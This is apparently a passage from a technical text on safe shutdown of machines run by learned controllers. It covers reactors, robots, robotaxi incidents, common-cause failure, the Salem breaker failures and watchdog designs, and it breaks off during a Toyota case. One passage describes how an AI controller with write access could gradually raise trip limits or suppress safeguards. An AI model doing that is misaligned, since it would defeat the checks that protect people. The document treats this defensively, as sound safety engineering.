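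Different parts of a chemical reactor can need different safe states. Many reactions give off heat and run faster as they get hotter. If an operator cuts all the electricity, the cooling pump stops, and the reaction may heat itself until the vessel bursts. Engineers therefore choose a fail position for each valve. When the power fails, the feed valve closes and the emergency cooling water valve opens.

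A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after the chain reaction ends. Immediately after shutdown, radioactive material in the fuel still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, which in a large reactor is about 200 megawatts of heat. This falls to around 1 per cent within hours but remains dangerous for much longer. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

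### Robots that fall over

Two-legged warehouse robots pose a similar problem. They stay upright only because their motors constantly correct their balance, so a category 0 stop can make them fall. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms), according to Mint. If a stiff pole as tall as a person (1.7 metres) tips over, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid would bend as it fell, so the pole is only a rough comparison, but the fall could still injure someone nearby.

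Existing standards were little help here. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to industry.

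ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. It applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The number of legs, wheels or arms does not matter. According to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped together all robots that may fall when they lose power (reported by ZDNet Korea).

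ISO approved the project in May 2025, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. She calls this schedule fast for a standard, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier with a seat in the working group, says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, so its requirements may still change.

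The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid that dances in a restaurant. It also leaves out homes and remote-controlled robots, and a second part will deal with integrating the robots into a particular workplace. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that the standards lag behind the technology, although most of the research concerns physical safety and includes ways of handling falls.

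Makers have meanwhile come up with their own measures. Neura Robotics builds a 176-pound (80-kilogram) two-legged robot, 4NE1. Its founder told Mint that if a knee joint, for example, stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance, and if it cannot, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This seems sensible, since a robot that folds up endangers a much smaller area than one that topples at full length. But this is the founder's description, not a test result, and the robot needs power, sensors and a working controller to try to regain its balance.

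If a trained policy keeps a legged robot balanced, a shutdown path that removes the policy's authority also removes the robot's balance, unless a simpler controller takes over (a handover that needs its own trigger) or the legs can fold safely without any control. Until someone demonstrates one of these, keeping people at a distance is the better protection. Agility, a robot maker in Oregon, already has humanoids working in a car-parts factory, but they work behind Plexiglas, where a fall can damage only the robot.

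### Cars that stop in the road

Several recent cases show that stopping can cause problems when many driverless cars do it in the wrong place. Stopping had long seemed a reasonable fallback because a car stays upright when it stops.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis came to a halt in Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports of people sitting in the cars for nearly two hours.

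Police reported no injuries and gave the cause only as a system failure. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, says that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud servers, that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, and that several vehicles ran into the stationary cars from behind. Neither Baidu nor the police had confirmed this account in the first reports, so it should be treated with caution. If it is correct, the cars could presumably still sense their surroundings and steer, and the fallback was far too drastic for the fault. According to the commentary, a draft Chinese standard would require such cars to handle a lost connection on their own. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported in July that China was again permitting robotaxis after a suspension of several months.

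In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of driverless Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars' rule for dark signals is to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision. So many cars asked at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

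Asking for confirmation is a cautious rule for one car at one broken traffic light, but with about 1,000 cars in the city, it blocked streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could keep emergency crews from getting through after an earthquake or in a fire. A designer who judges a safe state by looking at a single vehicle will miss this risk. The same event can send a whole fleet into the same fallback, so where the cars stop matters as much as whether they stop.

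Smaller incidents have continued. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reports that in March 2026 cars repeatedly got stuck, for unknown reasons, while turning right at one junction. On 4 July, about a dozen Waymos got caught in the crowds and road closures after San Francisco's fireworks. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* says that some stood until their batteries ran out. A stationary car with its computers running can stay in its safe state only until its battery runs out, and then someone has to tow it.

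The alternative is to match the fallback to what the car can still do. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had five such grades, which appear in a root-cause analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator:

| Grade | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Something harmless | Works until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | Part of a safety system, within tolerance | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns to the depot |
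| DS3 | Something that puts driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows down on the secondary system while steering clear of junctions |
| DS5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This fail-operational design selects a fallback based on which equipment still works, which is sensible for faults in the car. On 2 October 2023, all of the Cruise car's equipment worked, but the car chose the wrong fallback because its software had misunderstood what was happening outside.

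### The Cruise collision

A human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction that evening, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked just before impact but struck her at 18.6 miles an hour (8.3 metres per second), and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath.

The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on to find a better place to stop, dragging the pedestrian some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from the investigation reports. The wheel began to slip against her body 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, the car's software registered the slip as a fault and slowed the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that fault, the car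 might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent, the engineering consultancy that did the root-cause analysis, traced the movement to two mistakes. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact with an "outermost lane stop" and to a frontal impact with an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it tried to move over.

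The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that the term only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. Pulling out of traffic is a good response to a flat tyre, but it is terrible when a person is under the car. Cruise recalled its cars' software in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that the car could try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

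Koopman suspects that public anger about earlier Cruise cars blocking streets may have encouraged the company to get its cars out of the way quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited five seconds, they would have had a chance to keep it there. They might still have let it move, since the company first classed the accident as minor based on their report.

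Wuhan seems to call for a rule that cars leave the road, and San Francisco for a rule that they stay put, so a single fixed fallback will be wrong in one of the two situations. Choosing between them doesn't require a full picture of the scene. If a contact sensor registers any impact, the shutdown path can remove drive torque and keep it off until a person releases it, wherever the software locates the impact. On a road, some cars will then block a lane after hitting a plastic bag or a kerb. In a warehouse, such stops cause little disruption.

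### How much time there is

*Process safety time* is the time between a dangerous failure of control and the harm that follows if nothing intervenes. Everything the shutdown path does has to fit inside it:

detection time + logic time + time for the final element to make the system safe < process safety time

Suppose a reactor normally runs at 80 °C, becomes dangerous at 110 °C, and heats up by 3 °C a minute when its cooling fails. The process safety time is ten minutes. If the trip limit is 95 °C, the shutdown path detects nothing for the first five minutes and has five minutes left to act. A valve that takes thirty seconds to open is quick enough, even if the temperature keeps rising for two minutes before the emergency cooling takes effect. In a real reactor, the heating would speed up as the temperature rose, so the remaining time would be shorter than calculated here. Many process engineers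 allow the shutdown path only half of the process safety time, to leave room for such errors.

The robot's process safety time is much shorter and depends on where people are. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot reaches a worker standing two metres ahead in 1.33 seconds. With ten metres of empty aisle, it has 6.7 seconds. If the camera freezes in an empty aisle, a monitor that detects the freeze early can stop the robot before anybody is in danger. But the camera may also freeze just before somebody steps out from behind a shelf, so the designer has to base the time budget on the shortest process safety time that can reasonably occur.

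The Cruise collision shows how long detection can take, even on a car with many sensors. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about 21 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car. The software sent its braking command 0.53 seconds after the pedestrian entered the lane, when the car had covered roughly two thirds of that distance. Koopman, relying on Exponent's figures, says that braking immediately would have avoided the contact, but Exponent itself says in its summary that the collision may not have been avoidable.

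### Stopping the warehouse robot

Until the brakes act, the robot continues at full speed v for as long as detection and logic take. Then it slows at a steady rate a, which takes a distance of v²/2a:

stopping distance = v × (detection time + logic time) + v²/2a

If the monitor detects the failure in 0.20 seconds, the time the policy takes to issue four commands, and the safety controller's logic takes another 0.05 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 metres before the brakes act. The brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it travels another 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.5625 metres while braking, for a total of about 0.94 metres.

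If detection takes 1.0 second, about as long as the attentive worker with the stop button takes, the robot travels 1.575 metres before it starts to brake. The braking distance stays the same, so the total is 2.14 metres. The robot would hit a worker standing two metres away at about 0.7 metres per second, half its normal speed.

Rearranging the formula gives the time available for detection. If the robot has two metres in which to stop, braking takes up 0.5625 metres. It covers the remaining 1.44 metres in 0.96 seconds at full speed. Subtracting 0.05 seconds for logic leaves the monitor 0.91 seconds to detect a problem. These figures assume that the brakes perform normally. On a wet floor or with a heavy load, they may slow the robot by only 1 metre per second each second. The braking distance then doubles to 1.125 metres, and the time for detection falls to 0.53 seconds.

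### A person walking towards the robot

Workers do not always stand still. ISO 13855, the standard on where to put light curtains and similar devices, assumes that a person walks towards the danger at 1.6 metres per second and does not stop. Its basic formula for the smallest safe distance is

S = K × T + C

where K is the person's speed and T is the whole time from detection to standstill. C is an extra distance for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor reacts.

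The formula was written for machines that stay where they are, so for a mobile robot the designer has to add the robot's own stopping distance. With fast detection, the robot needs 0.25 seconds to react and 0.75 seconds to brake. In that one second, the person walks 1.6 metres and the robot travels 0.94, so they must be at least 2.54 metres apart when the failure begins. The same calculation for slower detection and for half the speed gives:

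| Robot's speed | Detection time | Robot travels | Person walks | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.20 s | 0.94 m | 1.60 m | 2.54 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.14 m | 2.88 m | 5.02 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.20 s | 0.33 m | 1.00 m | 1.33 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.93 m | 2.28 m | 3.21 m |

These distances leave out C. For a horizontal scanner near the floor, the 2010 edition of the standard sets C between 0.85 and 1.2 metres, depending on the scanner's height. Adding C would bring the first distance to at least 3.4 metres.

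Braking when anything is within two metres, which looked adequate earlier, is therefore too late for someone who walks straight at the robot. With fast detection, the robot would still be moving at about 0.6 metres per second when they collided. The designer can extend the scanner's zone, which would cause more stops for people who are only passing, or make the robot slow down whenever it cannot see far enough ahead.

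Stronger brakes help less than faster detection. Braking at 3 m/s² would shorten the first distance in the table from 2.54 to 1.95 metres, while cutting detection time from 1.0 to 0.20 seconds saves almost 2.5 metres. Strong braking can also cause an accident. An evenly packed box 80 cm tall and 20 cm deep, standing loose on the robot, begins to tip forward when braking reaches about 2.5 m/s².

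## Keeping the shutdown path separate from the controller

The stopping distances for the warehouse robot depend on the monitor and the brakes still working after the learned controller fails. If they share a part with the controller, they may fail too. A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables two supposedly separate channels. Designers guard against it by asking, for each part, what would happen if both channels lost it.

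### What to keep separate

| Shared item | A failure that sharing lets through |
|---|---|
| Sensors | The camera freezes on an empty aisle, and neither the policy nor the monitor detects the person who steps into it |
| Power | A voltage dip crashes the policy's computer and the monitor together, while the motor drives hold their last speed setting |
| Clock | The clock drops to half speed, so commands come half as often, but the monitor's timer also runs at half speed and shows the usual interval |
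| Processor | The policy takes up all the computing time, and the monitor's check never runs |
| Memory | A bug in the policy's software overwrites the monitor's speed limit with a larger number |
| Network | Camera images clog the network, and the stop message arrives half a second late, after another 75 centimetres of travel |
| Software | Both sides use the same routine to turn scanner readings into metres, and the routine has an error |
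| Final element | The stop signal passes through the same drive electronics as the commands, and the electronics hang |
| Maintenance staff | After changing the tyres, a technician enters the wrong wheel diameter on both sides, so both underestimate the speed |
| Write access | A routine update of the policy also replaces the file that holds the monitor's trip limits |

The controller and the shutdown path can safely share some parts. For example, one battery can power the policy's computer, the monitor and the motors if springs close the brakes when the power fails, because a flat battery then only stops the robot. Shared parts are dangerous when they can fail while the motors keep running. A camera or clock that keeps delivering believable but wrong values is worse than one that stops delivering values at all.

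Maintenance is probably the hardest part to separate, because few companies can afford two teams. They can still have a second person check the work, or service the controller and the shutdown path on different days so that a mistake on one has time to show up before the other is serviced.

### Which way information may flow

A monitor often needs data from the controller, for example to compare the commanded speed with the measured one. The usual rule is that the monitor may read from the controller, but the controller must not be able to delay, reconfigure or veto the monitor.

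A monitor that asks the policy for confirmation and waits for the reply breaks this rule, because a policy that has hung will delay it forever. So does a monitor that raises its speed limit when the policy reports an aisle without people. If the policy is wrong about where it is, the monitor then applies the wrong limit. A veto would let the policy cancel a stop by reporting that it has already seen the person and will steer around them. A request from the policy to stop is acceptable, since the worst it can cause is a spurious trip. (Some designs deliberately exchange more data than this, under strict limits.)

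Hardware can enforce part of the rule. If an optical cable has only a transmitter at the controller's end and only a receiver at the monitor's, the monitor cannot send the controller a request and wait for a reply. The trip limits can be stored in memory that accepts changes only while someone turns a key on the machine.

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, applies the same thinking to chemical plants in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. He argues that AI systems should never be able to modify shutdown logic, change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. One of his reasons is that a manipulated system can look normal while it moves a plant towards danger in small, individually plausible steps.

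In the reactor described earlier, which trips at 95 °C and becomes dangerous at 110 °C, a learned controller could raise the normal temperature from 80 to 94 °C over several months. This would shrink the margin, but the trip would still work. If the controller could also raise the trip limit by half a degree a week, the limit would reach the danger point in 30 weeks. Koelemij's essay is one practitioner's opinion, not a standard, but it is hard to see a good argument against his position on write access.

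### De-energise-to-trip

In a *de-energise-to-trip* design, the machine can run only while the shutdown path supplies power. On the warehouse robot, the monitor could feed a small current to the coil of a relay. The coil's magnetic field holds the contacts closed against a spring, and the closed contacts power the motors and hold the brakes open. When the monitor cuts the current, the spring opens the contacts, the motors lose torque and the brakes close. A broken wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply has the same effect.

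The opposite design, *energise-to-trip*, sends a current to stop the machine. A broken wire therefore goes unnoticed until the machine has to stop.

*Appendix A to Part 50* of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the general design criteria for nuclear power plants, requires this behaviour in Criterion 23. If a reactor's protection system loses electricity or compressed air, is disconnected, or is exposed to fire or flooding, it must fail into a safe state or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. The second option matters for machines like the drone, for which losing power is dangerous.

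A drawback of de-energise-to-trip is that any loose connector stops the machine. It also does not cover every fault. A large current can weld a relay's contacts together so that they stay closed after the coil releases them, so designers often put two relays in series. A monitor that freezes with its output on will keep the coil energised, so the monitor needs a watchdog too.

### Separation in plants, robots and reactors

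In process plants, IEC 61511 distinguishes the safety instrumented system from the basic process control system, which runs the plant from day to day. Suppose the control system is filling a tank to 70% when its level sensor sticks at 60%. The controller keeps the inlet valve open, and the tank overflows. A safety system that used the same sensor would also read 60% and do nothing. A safety system with its own sensor and shut-off valve can detect the rising level and stop the flow, even if the control valve has jammed. When a company replaces the control system with a learned controller, the safety system's sensor and valve can stay as they are, provided they are fast enough for whatever the new controller might do.

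Industrial robots duplicate the safety electronics as well. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) cites the robot standard ISO 10218-1 as requiring either SIL 2 with a *hardware fault tolerance* of 1, or performance level d with a Category 3 structure. Performance levels come from another standard, ISO 13849, and level d covers the same range of dangerous failures per hour as SIL 2. Both options mean that one fault must not disable the safety function. (The paper predates the 2025 edition of the robot standard.)

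The usual way to achieve this is a *two-channel architecture*. Two safety controllers each read the protective devices and operate their own switch in the motor's power supply. The switches are in series, so either controller can stop the robot alone. The controllers also compare results, and a disagreement stops the robot until somebody repairs the fault. This protects well against a broken chip or a stuck switch, but not against both channels receiving the same wrong measurement. It also does not ensure that the pair is independent of the learned policy.

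US nuclear rules let control and protection systems share some parts, but the designer must show that the protection system can tolerate the sharing. Under Criterion 24, if a shared part fails, what remains must still meet all the requirements for a protection system. One of these, in Criterion 21, is that no single failure may disable protection.

Suppose four transmitters measure the pressure in a reactor, any two high readings trip it, and one transmitter also feeds the control system. If that transmitter sticks at a low reading, the control system raises the pressure, so the same fault causes the disturbance and disables one of the channels meant to detect it. If another transmitter also fails, the remaining two can still trip the reactor. With only three transmitters at the start, one would be left and could not trip the reactor alone, so sharing a transmitter with the control system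 requires adding a fourth.

Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. Nuclear designers therefore plan the protection on the assumption that the controller may issue a dangerous command, and robot designers can do the same for a trained policy.

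### The Salem failures

In February 1983, the protection system at a nuclear plant in Salem, New Jersey, failed twice in four days. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* calls it the first time that a US commercial nuclear plant failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal. (A *scram* is a rapid shutdown of a reactor.)

At Salem Unit 1, an electric current held the control rods above the core. It flowed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods and stop the chain reaction. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device acted when its coil lost power, as in any de-energise-to-trip design, and the shunt device acted when its coil received power. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, issued *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) on the day of the second failure. According to the bulletin, some plants sent the automatic signal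 only to the undervoltage device, while the operators' manual signal went to both.

On 22 February, the water in the steam generators fell too low during startup, with the reactor at 20% power. The protection system sent its signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator who had seen the level falling tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of both events, says that investigators concentrated on why the reactor had been tripped manually and missed the breaker failure. The plant restarted, and on 25 February, at 12% power, the water fell too low again and the breakers again failed to open. The operators intervened after 25 seconds.

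The latches in both undervoltage devices had jammed. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. In 1974, after a breaker failed a test at another plant, Westinghouse, which supplied the breakers, had recommended that plants clean, inspect and lightly lubricate them, initially every six months. Single breakers had since stuck at several plants, including Salem in August 1982 and January 1983. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, workers applied an unapproved lubricant after the January failure, which may have contributed to the later jamming.

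The reactor suffered no damage. The NRC estimated the probability that each event would have led to core damage at 0.0023. The estimate is probably too high, because the model assumed conditions that may have been more demanding than such low power required. The model also assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten, so much of the remaining safety depended on them.

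Salem had duplicate breakers and a de-energise-to-trip design, but neither helped because both breakers had the same type of latch and the same poor maintenance. The shunt devices worked both times, but the automatic signal was not connected to them. The NRC therefore required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt devices as well. It also required all plants to test each trip feature separately, since a test that operates both devices at once will pass even if one of them has jammed.

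### The rule on diverse equipment

The regulator was preparing a broader rule. According to NRC guidance, it had been concerned about common-cause failure since at least 1969. In July 1983, its staff asked the commissioners to approve a final version of the rule (Dircks, 1983, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*). The rule took effect in 1984 as 10 CFR 50.62, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*.

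The rule requires backup equipment for when the normal trip system fails, and this equipment must be *diverse*, meaning of a different kind. All pressurised water reactors, the type at Salem, need a diverse system that starts the emergency feedwater and shuts off the turbine, so that the core still gets cooling if the control rods stay up. Reactors from Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a diverse way to cut the power to the rods. Boiling water reactors need another way to insert the rods, and a system that injects boron to stop the chain reaction if the rods don't go in.

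According to the NRC record, W. Kerr asked at a meeting about the Salem task force's report how a diverse scram system, which the task force proposed as a main remedy, would address the poor maintenance and poor management it had blamed. His question was fair, because a company that neglects one set of breakers may well neglect another. But different mechanisms are less likely to jam at the same time, as the shunt devices at Salem showed. The final rule did not require a diverse scram system for Westinghouse reactors.

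The rule also requires diversity only from the sensor's output onwards, so both systems may use the same sensors. That may be reasonable for a pressure transmitter, which fails in a few well-known ways. But in a robot that steers by camera, the camera is one of the parts most likely to give both systems wrong data.

10 CFR 50.62 remains in force, but the licensing rules around it may change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed a broad revision of those rules in July 2026 and hopes to send the final version to the commissioners around the end of the year.

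### What a small shared fraction does

If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Engineers usually correct this figure with the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. With p for the probability that one channel fails,

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

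If 5% of failures are shared, this is 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. Both channels then fail about once in 20,000 demands, some 50 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which limits what better or additional channels can achieve:

| Design | No shared failures | 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing once in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
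| Each channel ten times as reliable | 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A third channel, any one being enough | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The third channel barely helps if the shared event disables all three. Reducing the shared fraction of the original pair from 5% to 1% lowers the result to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so a designer with money left over should probably spend it on separation before buying another channel.

Five per cent is an example, and engineers often have to estimate β from a checklist because they have too few failures to count. For Salem, the NRC analysis gives a probability of 0.0015 that one breaker train fails, and of 0.19 that the other fails too once the first has. Both trains would therefore fail together about once in 3,500 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 440,000 demands.

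A learned controller and its monitor could share an even higher fraction of their failures. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands and half of these failures come from a camera they share. Both then fail together about once in 2,000 demands, so the monitor only halves the risk.

### What the policy and its monitor may share unnoticed

Two functions that look separate on a drawing may run on the same digital hardware, so sharing is easy to overlook. NRC staff list networks, controllers, power supplies, operator displays and two-way communications as shared resources that can weaken the separation described in a plant's safety report. According to other NRC guidance, engineers cannot use traditional analysis to predict how likely common-cause failures are in digital systems, but they can still work out the effects. A robot designer can likewise assume that a shared part has failed and check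 whether the robot would still stop.

The camera is the most obvious part that the controller and the shutdown path might share. A team that adds a person detector as a monitor may connect it to the policy's image stream because that stream is already available. If the stream freezes, the detector and the policy receive the same frozen picture, even if the detector runs on its own computer with software from another supplier. Two cameras are better, but a pallet can knock both out of line if they share a bracket, and low sun through a loading door can dazzle both.

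The policy and the monitor may also share a *GPU*, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. If the GPU's driver software crashes, both stop. A later update to the policy can also make the monitor miss its deadline, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Suppose the policy needs 30 milliseconds of every 50-millisecond cycle and the monitor needs 15. If a larger version of the policy needs 40 milliseconds, the total rises to 55, which is longer than the cycle.

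A shared map is easier to overlook than shared equipment because it is a file. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian tried to pull over partly because its map mislabelled the edge of a lane. In a warehouse, the map might mark an aisle as closed to people. The policy then drives through the aisle at full speed, and the monitor, using the same map, shrinks the zone in which its scanner looks for obstacles. If someone has moved the barrier since the map was made, the policy and the monitor will both wrongly treat the aisle as closed.

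To find dependencies that the monitor shares with the policy, the designer can trace each of the monitor's inputs back to a physical sensor, list every cable, driver, file and power supply along the way, and do the same for the policy. Anything on both lists needs an explanation. The lists should also include the engineers, because engineers who assume that workers always walk upright may build that assumption into both the monitor and the policy.

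### Putting both on one chip

Separate hardware costs money and takes up space, so manufacturers would like to combine it with the controller. Texas Instruments describes a trend towards smaller and cheaper equipment with integrated safety functions. Integration also removes connectors, which can fail, and lets the monitor read data without waiting for a network. The warehouse robot gains little from the extra speed. If a separate safety controller receives its data 10 milliseconds later, the robot travels another 1.5 centimetres, while the whole stop takes 94 centimetres. For a small drone, the saving in weight may matter more.

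Texas Instruments' *Single integrated safety controller* (2022) describes a compromise in which one safety channel runs on a core of the main processor, next to the application, and the other runs on a separate chip. If the main processor overheats, the separate chip can still stop the robot. In a more integrated layout, one channel runs on the computing processor and the other on the communications processor, with no extra safety chip. Texas Instruments counts both layouts as two-channel architectures, though it sells such processors and so has a commercial interest in that classification. Nvidia also offers a combined safety system.

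The conditions for running the policy and its monitor on one processor are demanding. Texas Instruments names isolated power and clock domains for the different cores, hardware that diagnoses its own faults, and *freedom from interference*, which means that a fault in one program cannot corrupt or delay another. When safety software and other software share a computer, IEC 61508 treats all of it as safety software unless the developer shows that failures in the other software cannot affect the safety functions. Without this evidence, a company would have to certify the policy to the monitor's level, which is currently out of reach for a large network.

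Regulators relax separation requirements where the risk is small. According to NRC guidance for research reactors and similar facilities, most of them can keep the risk to the public acceptably small without separating the protection system from other subsystems. Similar reasoning could apply to a light robot that moves too slowly to hurt anyone, but not to the warehouse robot, which moves at 1.5 metres per second among people.

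## Watchdogs and heartbeats for a controller that has stopped

Even a fully separate monitor needs a way to detect that the controller has stopped. A watchdog timer works well when the controller goes silent, but it misses many other faults, so engineers have developed stronger versions that require more from the controller than a regular signal.

### Four kinds of watchdog

The simplest watchdog is the timeout described earlier, a counter that runs down to zero unless the controller's program keeps resetting it. Engineers call resetting the counter *kicking* the watchdog. On the warehouse robot, the program could kick the watchdog with every command, and the counter could take 150 milliseconds to reach zero.

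A *windowed watchdog* also trips when a kick comes too early. Suppose kicks are due every 50 milliseconds and the window is open from 40 to 60 milliseconds after the previous kick. The watchdog trips at once if the program gets stuck in a loop that kicks thousands of times a second. It also trips at once if the controller's clock runs at double speed, as long as the watchdog has its own clock.

A *question-and-answer watchdog* sends the controller a number and checks that it returns a particular result within the window. The controller produces the result by running a series of calculations and memory checks, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. The number changes each time, so a faulty program that keeps repeating an old answer fails.

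*Deadline and program flow supervision* tracks the steps of a program. Programmers place checkpoints in the code, for example after the robot's program reads a new image, finishes the network's calculation and sends the command. A supervisor compares the program's progress through these checkpoints with a stored plan. AUTOSAR, the car industry's common software standard, distinguishes *alive supervision* (how often the program passes a checkpoint), *deadline supervision* (how long it takes between two checkpoints) and *logical supervision* (whether it passes the checkpoints in the right order).

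| Device | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple timeout | A crash, a power loss, a program that hangs before the kick | A runaway loop that keeps kicking |
| Windowed watchdog | The same, and kicks that come too fast | A hardware timer that kicks on schedule while the control program is dead |
| Question and answer | The same, and errors in calculation or memory | A dead control program next to a working program that answers the questions |
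| Deadlines and program flow | Dead, late or skipped steps in the control program | A complete and punctual calculation on an old camera image |

The devices work best together. If each checkpoint contributes a value to the answer that the watchdog requires, a program that skips a step cannot produce the correct answer. None of the devices can determine whether a command that arrives on time is sensible.

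A control computer usually runs several *tasks*, small programs that take turns on the processor. One task can stop while the others keep running, so it also matters which part of the program kicks the watchdog. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, says that the software must check every task before it kicks, so that the kicks stop if any task does. In a simple design, each task sets a flag when it finishes its work. A supervisor kicks the watchdog only if all the flags are set, then clears them for the next round.

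### The three levels of E-Gas

German car makers combined several of these checks in E-Gas, a monitoring concept for engines in which a motor, rather than a cable from the pedal, opens the throttle. An error in such a system can make the car accelerate by itself. E-Gas divides the work into three levels.

1. Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the accelerator pedal, computes how much torque the driver wants and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition.
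2. Level 2 checks the result. It uses a separate, simpler calculation to find the highest torque that the pedal position allows, estimates the torque the engine is really producing, and compares the two. If the pedal allows 80 newton metres and the engine produces 150 for longer than a set time, level 2 limits the engine.
3. Level 3 tests the processor on which the other two levels run. A separate monitoring unit asks it questions, and the right answers depend on the processor's basic operations and on level 2 having gone through all its steps. After several wrong answers, the monitoring unit cuts off the throttle motor and the fuel through its own connection.

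Level 2 shares a processor with the function it checks, which would normally be a serious weakness. This is acceptable in E-Gas because the level 3 monitoring unit is separate hardware and can shut the engine down without relying on the processor. The main processor also tests the monitoring unit by occasionally sending it a wrong answer on purpose and checking that the unit counts the error.

A learned controller would fit into level 1, but level 2 becomes harder to build because no formula gives the right steering command for a camera image, as a short formula gives the highest torque for a pedal position. Level 2 can still enforce limits, such as a top speed for each distance that a laser scanner measures. For level 3, the monitoring unit could send the network a stored test image and compare the output with the known result, allowing for small rounding differences. A correct output would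 show that the chip and the weights are intact, but it would not reveal a frozen camera, because the test image does not come from the camera.

### A dead task in a Toyota

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs blamed the car's electronic throttle, while Toyota suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator when she meant to brake.

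*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr showed the jury, sets out the plaintiffs' theory. Barr, one of their two software experts, had studied Toyota's source code for about 18 months with a team of engineers. The engine computer's main processor ran 24 tasks. One, called Task X in the slides, calculated the throttle angle from the pedal position. A second task read this angle from memory and moved the throttle to match.

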